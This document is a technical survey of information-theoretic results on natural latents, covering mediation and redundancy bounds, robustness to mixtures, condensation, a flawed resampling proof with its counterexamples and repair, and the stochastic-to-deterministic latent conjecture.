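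Wentworth and Lorell want to use natural latents as a basis for translating concepts between agents with different models. Two people, or a person and an AI system, can make the same predictions but explain them with different unobserved variables, so their agreement doesn't show that either can express the other's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent, Alice, uses a natural latent, that latent is nearly a function of any latent variable that another agent, Bob, uses to explain the dependence between the same observations.

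### Mediation and redundancy

Let X and Y be the observed variables and V a latent variable. V mediates between X and Y if they are independent given V, and the mediation error is I(X;Y|V).

V is redundant if X alone and Y alone each carry the information V has about the pair. The deterministic form of this condition requires that X and Y each determine V, and its errors are H(V|X) and H(V|Y). The stochastic form requires that V adds no information about either observed variable once the other is known, and its errors are I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X).

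V is a deterministic natural latent if its mediation error and both deterministic redundancy errors are small, and a stochastic natural latent if its mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors are small. Since I(V;X|Y) is at most H(V|Y), every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, but a stochastic one need not be deterministic. For example, let X and Y be copies of one fair bit, and let V consist of that bit and ten independent random bits. The mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, but the deterministic redundancy error H(V|X) is ten bits.

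### A mediator nearly determines a redundant variable

Suppose V mediates between X and Y, and another variable W is redundant. Any information that X and Y share has to pass through V, so V should determine W. The approximate theorem is

H(W|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + H(W|X) + H(W|Y).

To prove it, first split the uncertainty about W into the part that X removes and the part that remains:

H(W|V) = I(W;X|V) + H(W|X,V).

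The last term is at most H(W|X). For the other term, the chain rule gives

I(W;X|V) ≤ I(W,Y;X|V) = I(X;Y|V) + I(W;X|Y,V),

and I(W;X|Y,V) is at most H(W|Y). Adding the pieces proves the theorem, which holds for all distributions and any size of error.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves the same result with graphs. The proof starts from X ← V → Y, attaches one copy of W to X and another to Y, and then drops X and Y. The paper leaves open whether a small H(W|V) means that some function of V equals W with high probability. The earlier bound on the best guess shows that it does. For example, if H(W|V) is 0.03 bits, the best guess of W from V is wrong at most about 2 per cent of the time.

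### Minimal, maximal and unique

Let V be Alice's deterministic natural latent and V′ any latent with which Bob explains the dependence between X and Y. With V in the role of W and V′ as the mediator, the theorem gives

H(V|V′) ≤ I(X;Y|V′) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y).

So every good mediator nearly determines V, which makes V approximately the smallest mediator. The bound depends on Alice's redundancy errors and Bob's mediation error. Alice can check her own errors but has to make an assumption about Bob's.

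V is also approximately the largest redundant variable, because it nearly determines every other redundant variable W. The natural latent is approximately unique in the sense that if V and V′ are both natural latents with all errors at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other.

V and V′ come from separate models, so neither model specifies how they vary together. The bound holds for any joint distribution of the two, because each term on the right involves only one of them. But a joint distribution consistent with both models exists only if the models agree on the distribution of (X, Y), so the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X and Y.

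Conversely, suppose V is a mediator and Alice wants every other mediator to determine it to within ε bits. X is a mediator because Y is independent of X given X, and Y is a mediator for the same reason. Therefore H(V|X) and H(V|Y) must both be at most ε, which makes V redundant. So only natural latents give Alice her guarantee if Bob may choose any mediator. If we ruled out latents as crude as a copy of X, a weaker condition might be enough.

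For stochastic natural latents, the guarantee concerns information about the observations. If V and V′ are independent given X and Y, a similar proof gives

I(V;X,Y|V′) ≤ I(X;Y|V′) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X).

*Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains that this means Bob's latent contains, up to the error, all the information about the observations that is relevant to Alice's. It doesn't determine any noise in Alice's latent, such as the ten random bits above. The inequality can fail without the independence condition. For example, if X and V′ are independent fair bits, Y is constant, and V records whether X and V′ differ, the right-hand side is zero but the left-hand side is one bit.

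### Two batches of coin tosses

In the earlier example of two batches of 1,000 coin tosses, let X and Y be the batches, V the coin's bias and W the median of the first batch. The only nonzero error is H(W|Y), so the theorem bounds H(W|V) by 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, half of Wentworth and Lorell's stated bound of about 0.12 bits.

A normal approximation gives the true value of H(W|V). For a bias near one half, the proportion of heads in 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 1/(2√1000) = 0.0158. If the bias lies z standard deviations above one half, the batch has a majority of heads with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging the entropy over the uniform prior gives

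H(W|V) ≈ 0.0158 × ∫ h(Φ(z)) dz ≈ 0.0158 × 2.61 = 0.041 bits.

The same calculation explains the 0.058. Someone who has only the second batch must predict the first from a noisy proportion. The difference between the two proportions has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and √2 × 0.041 = 0.058. So the bound with separate errors is about 1.4 times the true value, and the stated bound is about 2.8 times the true value. The proof loses the factor of √2 when it replaces H(W|Y,V) with H(W|Y), which ignores how much knowing the bias helps someone who already has the second batch.

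The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them, so its mediation error is about 2.9 bits.

The exact bias, by contrast, mediates perfectly, but no finite batch determines it exactly, so H(V|X) is infinite. Rounding the bias to ten equal intervals reduces H(V|X) to about 0.31 bits, out of a total entropy of 3.32 bits. The batches still share some information about where the bias lies within its interval, so the mediation error is no longer zero. Finer intervals reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy errors.

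In the stochastic form, the exact bias has a redundancy error of about half a bit. The information that n tosses give about the bias grows as ½ log n, so a second batch of equal size adds about half a bit, however large the batches are.

### The size of the latent and the number of observables

The bias's error of half a bit never shrinks, but it matters less as the latent carries more information. By the stochastic bound, any exact mediator is missing at most one bit of what the tosses reveal about the bias. That is one bit out of 4.9 with two batches of 1,000 tosses, and one bit out of 9.9 with two batches of a million.

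The same comparison can show that a guarantee is empty. A flag that is 1 once in a thousand cases has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits, so it is redundant to within 0.02 bits even if it is unrelated to X and Y, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee about it. A redundancy error therefore has to be small compared with H(V), and a mediation error small compared with I(X;Y), which is the mediation error of a constant. *A visual guide to natural latents* has an example with a mediation error of 0.9 bits but doesn't state whether that is small. The example's two variables have ten values each and can share at most 3.3 bits, so an error of 0.9 bits is substantial.

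Wentworth and Lorell warn that their bound gets worse as the number of observed variables grows. It doesn't have to if each variable alone nearly determines W, because we can then apply the theorem to any two variables and ignore the rest. But a single roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so in their example of 1,000 rolls they rely on the weaker condition that any 999 of the rolls nearly determine the bias. *A summary of condensation* calls this kind of condition weak redundancy.

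Under weak redundancy, the errors of all the variables enter the bound. If X₁, …, X_n are exactly independent given V, then

H(W|V) ≤ Σ H(W | all the observed variables except X_i).

The proof uses the chain rule to add the variables one at a time. Because the variables are independent given V, X_i adds at most as much information about W after the earlier variables as it does after all the others, and that amount is at most the i-th term of the sum.

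Let W be the median of 1,000 tosses, counting 500 heads as a majority. One toss affects the median only if the other 999 include exactly 499 heads, which has probability 0.001. Each term is then about 0.001 bits, and the thousand terms add up to about one bit, which is useless as a bound because the entropy of W is one bit.

Grouping the tosses into two halves of 500 solves the problem. Each half determines the median of the whole to within about 0.041 bits, so the theorem for two variables gives a bound of 0.082 bits, twice the true value. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for the die.

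The growth with n isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose ten independent bits are each 1 with probability one in a million, W records whether any of them is 1, and V is constant. Any nine of the bits determine W to within 0.000021 bits, but H(W|V) is 0.00018 bits, more than eight times as much.

### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

The theory's weak point is its assumption that Alice and Bob predict X and Y identically. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that allowing a small KL divergence between their predictions can change the natural latent completely.

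The construction starts with two distributions over a pair of million-bit strings, X and Y. Under P₀, X is uniform and Y is a copy of it, as if a channel had transmitted X perfectly, and the natural latent is X. Under Q₀, the strings are uniform and independent, as if the channel were broken, and the natural latent is a constant. Alice assigns probability 2^(−50) to Q₀ and the rest to P₀. Bob reverses these probabilities.

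The KL divergence between Alice's distribution and Bob's is about 50 bits in either direction. Under Alice's distribution, V = X mediates exactly, and the larger of its redundancy errors is about 1,000,000 × 2^(−50), or 0.0000000009 bits. Under Bob's distribution, the constant has a mediation error of about the same size. Both latents are therefore almost perfectly natural, but V = X contains a million bits about X and the constant contains none. With n bits and a probability of 2^(−m), the errors are about n/2^m and the divergence is about m bits, so no bound proportional to the errors and the divergence can limit the difference between the latents.

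The mixture also removes Alice's exact natural latent. Every pair of strings can now occur, so only constants are exactly redundant, by the argument about common functions in the previous section. A constant leaves nearly a million bits of mediation error under her distribution. V = X is still an approximate natural latent, which is a good reason to prefer approximate definitions here.

How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small difference. 50 bits is small next to a million, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1, so Alice and Bob expect almost entirely different observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers another measure of closeness, but its authors want to keep KL divergence because it fits the information-theoretic methods they hope to use later.

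Total variation does give a usable guarantee. Suppose the agents' distributions of X and Y are within t of each other, and Alice computes V, which has d values, by a fixed rule. Under Bob's distribution, the sharp continuity bound for conditional entropy raises each of her redundancy errors by at most t log(d − 1) + h(t), for t up to 1 − 1/d. His latent V′ therefore determines V to within

I(X;Y|V′) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y) + 2(t log(d − 1) + h(t)),

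where Alice's errors are under her distribution and Bob's is under his. For a million-bit latent and t of one in a million, the additional error is only 2 bits. At t = 0.01 it is 20,000 bits, or 2 per cent of the latent's entropy.

*Minimal motivation of natural latents* describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole, and replies that the agents could resolve such differences by experiment, since the agents make different predictions. In this example, one transmission is enough. If all million bits match, Bob will conclude that the channel works, because the probability of a match by chance is 2^(−1,000,000). The reply is weaker when the agents can't run the experiment or have to communicate before they do.

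Another response is to require that the latent be approximately natural for a mixture of several distributions and stay so when the weights change. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that such a latent is approximately natural for each component. The constant latent fails this requirement. V = X also fails, because at equal weights H(X|Y) is about half a million bits.

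A much better latent is V, which equals X if the two strings match and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is practically zero for any weights, and its redundancy errors are at most one bit, because given X or Y alone, the only uncertainty about V is whether the strings match. Under both Alice's and Bob's distributions, these errors are far below a billionth of a bit. The agents can therefore use the same rule for V and disagree only about how often V is blank.

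*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* makes the related suggestion of using latents built by resampling, which the next section explains. In the paper's example, the agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value of the latent implies. Its authors didn't know whether this holds beyond the example. They also suggest avoiding the problem by defining natural latents for a single true distribution of the environment, which neither agent can observe directly.

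### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, offers a similar guarantee for models with many latent variables. Each latent is tagged with the observed variables it helps to determine, and the latents tagged with an observed variable must together determine it exactly. To answer a question about some of the observed variables, we read every latent tagged with at least one of them. The score for the question is the sum of these latents' entropies, each conditional on the latents that have all of its tags and at least one other. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the question. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that joint entropy for every question.

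*Elementary condensation* gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two in that topic. If we store the topic once, tagged with all three words, and add one bit for each word, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 3 bits, which is their joint entropy. If we store each word separately, the same question requires reading 4 bits, because we read the topic twice.

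The topic is also a natural latent of the three words, and *A summary of condensation* shows that this connection between condensations and natural latents is general. If V has mediation and deterministic redundancy errors of at most ε, we can build a condensation by tagging V with every observed variable and storing each observed variable under its own tag. The cost of any question then exceeds the joint entropy by at most 2ε, one ε from mediation and one from redundancy. Conversely, a good condensation gives a weakly redundant mediator for any group of observed variables. This mediator is a full natural latent if subsets of the group share almost nothing beyond what the whole group shares.

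By the agreement theorem, if two condensations of the same variables are perfect, then for each set of tags, the latents with exactly those tags, together with all the latents above them, are functions of the corresponding latents in the other model. The approximate version is more complicated because information can leak into neighbouring latents. It bounds the entropy of one model's latent given a chosen set of the other model's latents, and this set usually has to be somewhat larger than its counterpart in the exact version. The bound includes conditional mutual informations that measure how far the latents depart from the Bayesian network of a perfect condensation.

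In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat proposes a condition called almost perfect condensation to get simpler bounds. Roughly, any large enough set of the observed variables that a latent affects must nearly determine it. The bias of a coin is an example, since many tosses nearly determine it but a single toss doesn't. If two models satisfy the condition, a small set of latents in one nearly determines each latent in the other. If the sets of tags are also far enough apart, the latents correspond one to one. Eisenstat says such theorems are provable but doesn't give the proofs there, and he asks for less artificial examples.

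*Condensation* explains that even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist, because conditioning can create dependence. One example is two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. In a perfect condensation, each observed variable determines every latent tagged with it. Any two of these bits are independent, so a latent with two or more tags has to be constant. That leaves three separate bits to store, although the joint entropy is only two bits.

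Experiments haven't tested the agreement theorem either. *Elementary condensation* used the cost to rank methods of extracting features from small language models, but didn't check whether two low-cost models find the same latents.

Condensation still assumes that the agents make identical predictions, and as *Condensation and relevance* points out, it also requires them to share the observed variables from the start. Tiny mixtures also affect it. The conversion above turns Alice's latent and Bob's constant into two condensations, each perfect to within about two billionths of a bit under its own distribution, but their shared latents still differ by a million bits.

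## Resampling a latent variable: a bound that failed and what replaced it

A stochastic natural latent V can contain randomness that neither X nor Y determines. Resampling replaces V with a new variable V′, drawn from P(V|Y) without using X. In the earlier example, where V consists of a bit that X and Y share and ten random bits, V′ has the same shared bit and ten new random bits, so it is as natural as V.

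Resampling makes one redundancy error, I(V′;X|Y), zero because V′ depends on X only through Y. The other, I(V′;Y|X), ought to stay small, because X and Y each carry almost all the information V gives about the observations. It does stay small when I(V;X|Y) is exactly zero, since P(V|Y) then equals P(V|X,Y) and V′ has the same joint distribution with X and Y as V does.

### The claim of August 2025

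Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed an approximate version. If I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X) are both at most ε, and every combination of values has positive probability, then

I(V′;Y|X) ≤ 9ε.

They needed this claim for one step of a larger proof, which the next section covers. A numerical search seemed to support it. The largest new error the search found was about four times the sum of the old errors, so they expected to improve on the factor of 9.

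Three distributions make the argument easier to follow:

- Q(x,y,v) = P(x,y) P(v|y), the joint distribution after resampling from Y
- S(x,y,v) = P(x,y) P(v|x), the joint distribution after resampling from X instead
- R(x,y,v) = P(x,y) Q(v|x), the result of resampling from Y and then from X.

The old errors are D(P||Q) = I(V;X|Y) and D(P||S) = I(V;Y|X). The new error is D(Q||R) = I(V′;Y|X).

### The three steps of the proof

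The proof begins by scaling the errors down. Let U equal V with probability p and otherwise be blank. A blank gives no information about X or Y, so every error for U is p times the corresponding error for V, both before and after resampling. The ratio of new to old errors therefore doesn't depend on p. If a distribution violated the bound, a scaled-down version with tiny errors would violate it too, so it's enough to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.

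Next, the proof replaces KL divergence with squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

Some authors halve this sum. When P and Q are close, D(P||Q) in nats is approximately 2H². For coins with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, D is 0.0201 nats and 2H² is 0.0203. Wentworth and Lorell also used the fact that D is at least H², so H² goes to zero whenever D does.

The last step is geometry. The Hellinger distance H is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors of square roots, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. The path from Q to R goes through P and S:

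- From Q to P, the distance is at most √(ε/2), by the premise about I(V;X|Y).
- From P to S, it is at most √(ε/2), by the premise about I(V;Y|X).
- From S to R, it is no more than the distance from P to Q. For each x, P(v|x) and Q(v|x) are averages over y of P(v|x,y) and P(v|y), and averaging can't increase H², by Jensen's inequality.

The whole path has length at most 3√(ε/2). Doubling the square of this gives 9ε.

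Wentworth and Lorell also described the result as a factor of 9/2 on the sum of the old errors, which follows only if the two errors are equal. For errors a = I(V;X|Y) and b = I(V;Y|X), the same path gives (2√a + √b)², which can be as large as 5(a + b).

### The flaw

Before finding anything wrong, Jeremy Gillen commented that the scaling step felt like magic and made him suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the larger proof before they found the error, as they recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The scaling and the geometry are each valid, but the scaling doesn't produce the conditions that the approximation D ≈ 2H² requires.

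That approximation is an expansion in powers of (√P − √Q)/√P, so it requires Q/P to be near 1. Scaling multiplies the probability of every non-blank outcome by p under both distributions, which leaves Q/P unchanged for those outcomes. The blank has the same probability under both, so it contributes no error. All of the error therefore comes from the non-blank outcomes, where the approximation is as bad as it was before scaling.

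Two outcomes are enough to show this. Suppose P gives one outcome probability z and Q gives it z/100. At z = 0.01, D(P||Q) is 0.0362 nats and 2H² is 0.0162. At z = 0.000001, they are 0.00000362 and 0.00000162. The divergence is about 2.23 times 2H² in both cases, even though both quantities go to zero as z does. If Q gives the outcome probability z/10,000 instead, the factor is about 4.2, and lowering Q's probability further makes it as large as we like.

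Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the error might not be fatal, because the expansion weights each term by P, so the third-order term does go to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so dropping the third-order term is never justified. After checking the algebra and the code, they agreed that the step fails.

### Counterexamples

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood reported a counterexample to the theorem itself, so a different proof would not help. In their distribution, the new error is more than ten times the larger of the old ones. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches but had taken them for rounding errors. They then took the example further and found a limit in which the ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones is 5(r + 1)/11. The parameter r can be arbitrarily large,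 so no constant can replace the 9.

A fire alarm gives a simpler example with the same outcome. Let X record whether there is a fire and Y whether the alarm rings. Every fire sets off the alarm, and fires and false alarms each have probability m. Let V be X itself. Then V mediates exactly, and I(V;Y|X) is zero. The only error is I(V;X|Y), which is 2m bits, because the alarm rings with probability 2m and a ringing alarm leaves one bit of uncertainty about X.

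V′ is a guess made from the alarm alone. When the alarm rings, V′ is a fair coin toss, so in half of all false alarms it wrongly indicates a fire. Someone who knows only that there is no fire expects this with a probability of about m/2, so each occurrence is a surprise of about log (2/m) bits. The new error is

I(V′;Y|X) ≈ (m/2) log (1/m) + 0.22m.

This is 5.1 times the old error when m is one in a million, and 10.1 times when m is one in a trillion. The ratio grows without limit as m shrinks, but only logarithmically. The mediation error I(X;Y|V′) also rises, from zero to about the same amount as the new redundancy error. Resampling can therefore damage a latent that almost perfectly satisfied all three conditions for a natural latent.

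The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, which isn't true here. Mixing in a small enough amount of the uniform distribution fixes that and barely changes the errors. Resampling from X would leave this V intact, but this doesn't work in general. If we combine two independent systems of this kind, with the roles of X and Y swapped in one of them, resampling from either side damages the combined latent variable.

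In the original numerical search, counting the mediation error among the old errors looked promising, because the new error was at most roughly equal to the sum of all three. In one of Gillen and Harwood's examples, however, the new error is 3.39 times that sum and 9.77 times the largest of the three errors. The fire alarm example shows that the ratio of the new error to the sum has no upper limit either.

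### Applying both redundancy conditions in turn

Part of the idea does survive in KL divergence. With some help from a language model, Wentworth and Lorell proved that

D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q) + D(P||S).

Imposing one redundancy condition and then the other moves the distribution no further from P than the two separate errors added together. To prove it, split the logarithm of P/R into log (P/S) + log (S/R). The second part equals log (P(v|x)/Q(v|x)), which depends only on x and v. P and S have the same distribution of (X, V), so its average under P is the same as its average under S. Hence

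D(P||R) = D(P||S) + D(S||R).

The last term is the divergence between the distributions of (X, V) under P and under Q. Ignoring Y can't increase a KL divergence, so this term is at most D(P||Q).

For the fire alarm, D(P||R) is about 1.7m bits, within the bound of 2m. The failed theorem concerned D(Q||R), which is an average under Q. Wrong indications of fire never occur under P, so they add nothing to D(P||R), but they make up most of D(Q||R). The inequality shows that R is still a good model of the original latent, but not how redundant the resampled latent is.

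The same proof works if we impose redundancy first and mediation second. Resampling from Y preserves the distribution of (Y, V), so the mediated version of Q differs from the mediated version of P only in the distribution of X given V. The total divergence from P is then at most I(V;X|Y) + I(X;Y|V). Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured this version with an unspecified constant, and their numerical test suggested a constant of 1.

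They also considered a version for arbitrary graphs, which Lorell refuted numerically. A small example shows how it fails. Let X be a fair bit, let Y be a copy of X with extremely rare errors, and let Z be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. The graph X → Z ← Y has an error of about 1 bit, because it treats X and Y as independent. The graph with an arrow from X to Y and nothing attached to Z has almost no error. Imposing the first graph makes X and Y independent, so Z is 1 half the time. Imposing the second graph on the result gives three independent fair bits. This distribution is about 2 bits away from P, which is twice the sum of the two graphs' errors.

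With k identical records in place of Z, the distance is about k + 1 bits, while the errors still add up to about one bit. So no single constant works for all graphs, but one that depends on the number of variables does. By the chain rule, each variable's conditional distribution in the second graph adds at most the first graph's error, so the total for n variables is at most n times the first graph's error plus the second graph's error.

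### Lorell's theorem in Jensen–Shannon divergence

The geometric step needs a measure of error that obeys a triangle inequality at every scale. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, found one that is closely related to KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

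JS(P||Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M).

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose whether to draw a sample from P or from Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is the mutual information between the coin flip and the sample, so it is at most one bit. It is symmetric, and its square root is a metric and so obeys the triangle inequality.

Let a, b and c be the Jensen–Shannon errors of the original latent. They are JS(P||Q), JS(P||S) and the divergence of P from its mediated version, P(v) P(x|v) P(y|v). Lorell proved that after resampling from Y, one redundancy error is zero and

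- the other redundancy error is at most (2√a + √b)²
- the mediation error is at most (2√a + √c)².

Both are at most 5(a + b + c). For redundancy, the proof again follows the path from Q through P and S to R. The three parts have lengths at most √a, √b and √a, now without any approximation. (Lorell's statement of one lemma has R where the proof needs S, but the argument is sound.) For mediation, the path goes from Q to P, then to the mediated version of P, and then to the mediated version of Q. The last part has length at most √a, because the two mediated versions differ only in the distribution of X given V. Lorell also tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, using random sampling and a search for violations, and found no violations.

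The geometric argument in the original proof gives a similar result when redundancy is measured in squared Hellinger distance, and the errors don't have to be small. For the fire alarm example, the table shows the redundancy error after resampling divided by the error before it, under each measure.

| Probability of a fire, m | KL divergence | Squared Hellinger distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
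|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| one in a million | 5.1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| one in a trillion | 10.1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A commenter on Lorell's post suggested that the difference arises because D(P||Q) can be small even when Q gives a fair amount of probability to outcomes that are rare under P. The conclusion is about D(Q||R), which weights those outcomes by their probability under Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages under both P and Q, so a premise that uses it already accounts for those outcomes.

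Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should change its measure, and said the Jensen–Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc. Another commenter defended KL divergence as a measure of the efficiency lost by compressing or predicting data with the wrong model, a loss that any efficient agent has a reason to keep low. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such direct connection to an agent's efficiency. It also lacks KL's simple chain rule, so the graph rules of the earlier sections don't carry over to it unchanged.

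### The cost of returning to KL divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(P||Q) is ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M), where M is the average of P and Q. This choice of M minimises the sum, so replacing M with Q shows that JS(P||Q) is at most ½ D(P||Q). If both KL redundancy errors are at most ε, Lorell's theorem therefore bounds the new Jensen–Shannon error by 4.5ε.

The difficulty lies in turning that conclusion back into a KL bound, which requires a limit on how far apart Q and R can be at a single outcome. Resampling provides one. Q(v|x) is an average of P(v|y) over the values of y that can occur with x, so Q can exceed R by a factor of at most 1/P(y|x). Let κ be the smallest positive value of P(y|x). For ratios r up to 1/κ,

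r ln r − r + 1 ≤ (2 + ln (1/κ)) (√r − 1)².

Setting r = Q/R and averaging under R gives D(Q||R) ≤ (2 + ln (1/κ)) H²(Q,R) in nats. Since H² never exceeds D, the geometric argument limits H²(Q,R) to 9ε. So the August theorem becomes true with an additional factor:

I(V′;Y|X) ≤ 9 (2 + ln (1/κ)) ε.

For the fire alarm with m at one in a million, this bound allows the error to grow by a factor of about 142, but it grows by a factor of 5.1. The constant is loose, but this example shows that some logarithmic dependence on the smallest probability is unavoidable.

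If P(y|x) has no useful lower limit, we can instead use d, the number of values V can take. Pinsker's inequality and the same path give a total variation distance t between Q and R of at most 3√(ε/2), with ε in nats. Q and R have the same distribution of (X, V), so the new error is the difference between their values of H(V|X,Y). The sharp continuity bound limits this difference to t log(d − 1) + h(t). With ε = 0.0001 nats and d = 1,024, the bound is 0.36 bits, about 2,500 times the original error.

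## From a random latent variable to a deterministic one

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that deterministic natural latents can replace stochastic ones. The conjecture was that if X and Y have a stochastic natural latent whose three errors are each at most ε, they also have a deterministic one whose errors are at most a small multiple of ε. A factor of 2 or 3 would have been small enough. The bound also had to hold for large ε and go to zero with ε.

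The deterministic form gives cleaner guarantees, because the stochastic theorems hold only if the two agents' latents are independent given the observations. Wentworth and Lorell thought an early version of *Natural Latents* was mediocre because it used stochastic latents and needed a confusing caveat throughout. But the stochastic form covers more cases, such as the exact bias of a coin. If the conjecture holds, we can use the deterministic form without giving up those cases.

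### The exact case and the biased coin

If all three errors are zero, the double Markov property gives a variable W such that X and Y each determine W, and V is independent of (X, Y) given W. Since X and Y are independent given V, and each determines W, W is independent of itself given V, so V determines W. V carries no information about (X, Y) beyond what W carries, so the distribution of (X, Y) is the same given V as given W, which makes W a mediator too. W is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

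For the approximate case, it helps to notice that the two definitions agree when W is a function of the pair (X, Y). Nothing about W is then uncertain once X and Y are known, so

I(W;Y|X) = H(W|X) − H(W|X,Y) = H(W|X).

The conjecture therefore asks how much the errors grow if we allow only functions of (X, Y) instead of all random latents.

Wentworth and Lorell give two batches of 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias as an example of a hard case. The rolls determine the leading digits of the bias but not the later ones, so *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* treats the bias as determined only to a reasonable precision. Choosing the precision is difficult because coarser rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation.

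For the earlier batches of 1,000 coin tosses, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of one bit. Now let W be the proportion of heads in the first batch, rounded to intervals that are r times as wide as the standard deviation of the difference between the two batches' proportions. A normal approximation gives

H(W|X) = 0, H(W|Y) ≈ 2.61/r, I(X;Y|W) ≈ log r − 2.05 + 2.61/r.

The total is smallest, at 1.25 bits, when r ≈ 3.6, which means about 20 intervals. H(W|Y) is then 0.72 bits and the mediation error is 0.53 bits. Larger batches need more intervals but give the same total.

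Rounding works here because the bias is a number. The values of a general latent may not be numbers, and the best function can change abruptly. For the noisy bit, the total error is h(q) for a copy of X and 1 − h(q) for a constant. The better choice switches from the copy to the constant at q = 0.11, where both errors are half a bit. Several people tried to build W by grouping values of V that predict similar observations, but couldn't find a grouping rule that switches at the right value of q.

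### The Pareto proof of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It assumes that every pair of values of X and Y can occur. The proof first resamples V from Y, which makes I(V;X|Y) zero. It then replaces the resampled latent with a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other latent lowers any of the three errors without raising another. The replacement can be chosen to be at least as good as the resampled latent on all three errors, so its I(V;X|Y) is also zero.

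A Pareto-optimal latent minimises some weighted sum of the errors. Let a be the weight on I(V;Y|X) and b the weight on I(X;Y|V). Setting the derivative with respect to P(v|x,y) to zero shows that if v and v′ can both occur with the same y, then for every x,

a log (P(v|y)/P(v′|y)) + b log (P(v)/P(v′)) = (a + b) log (P(v|x)/P(v′|x)).

The left side doesn't depend on x, so P(v|x)/P(v′|x) must be the same for every x, and v and v′ therefore give the same distribution of X. Merging them doesn't change the mediation error, because V affects that error only through H(X|V). Merging also can't increase the redundancy errors, by the data-processing inequality. Once we have merged all such values, only one value of V can occur with each y, so V is a function of Y and H(V|X) equals I(V;Y|X). The deterministic latent has errors no larger than those of the resampled one.

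Wentworth and Lorell thought this gave a factor of 9. The resampling step failed because it can multiply the errors by an arbitrarily large factor. The Pareto argument still turns any latent into a deterministic one without increasing the errors, but only when one redundancy condition holds exactly. In their numerical experiments, Pareto-optimal latents often lacked the structure that the proof uses.

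The proof failed, but that didn't refute the conjecture. In the fire alarm example, resampling ruins the latent, but the original latent is a copy of X and so was already a good deterministic latent.

### Constants, copies and binary variables

After finding the flaw, Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture another way. They reported their progress in January 2026. For any X and Y, three deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), a copy of X has H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has H(Y|X). Some deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

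min(I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)).

The conjecture would follow if every random latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. Gillen and Harwood tried to derive such a lower bound by contradiction and didn't succeed. They then treated a random latent as a mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its parts' errors, but the proof needs a bound in the other direction. The reverse inequalities they tried gave a factor that grows without limit as one of the mixing weights shrinks.

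A commenter then showed that no such lower bound holds in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k fair bits whose first k bits match and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copies of X and Y each have an error of k bits. A proof therefore has to include functions that keep part of X and discard the rest.

For the noisy bit, Gillen and Harwood compared the best deterministic latents with the best random ones that a computer could find. When X and Y agree, the best random latent equals their common value, except for a small probability of error. When they disagree, its value is chosen by a coin toss. At q = 0.11, the best error probability is about 0.05, which gives the last row of the table.

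| Latent at q = 0.11 | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.500 bits | 0 | 0.500 bits |
| copy of X | 0 | 0.500 bits | 0.500 bits |
| noisy vote | 0.070 bits | 0.205 bits | 0.275 bits |

The ratio of the totals is 1.82, the largest that Gillen and Harwood found for a fair bit and its noisy copy. They proved that the noisy vote is a local optimum, but not that it is the global one. Searches over other pairs of binary variables, and over variables with three values each, found no larger ratio. The three-value search often got stuck in poor local optima, so it is weaker evidence that no larger ratio exists.

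### The theorem of 2026

Lorell published a proof of the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It states that for any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function W of (X, Y) such that, for every latent V,

I(X;Y|W) + H(W|X) + H(W|Y) ≤ C (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)).

C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values X and Y have, and the theorem requires no lower limit on the probabilities. The same W works for every V.

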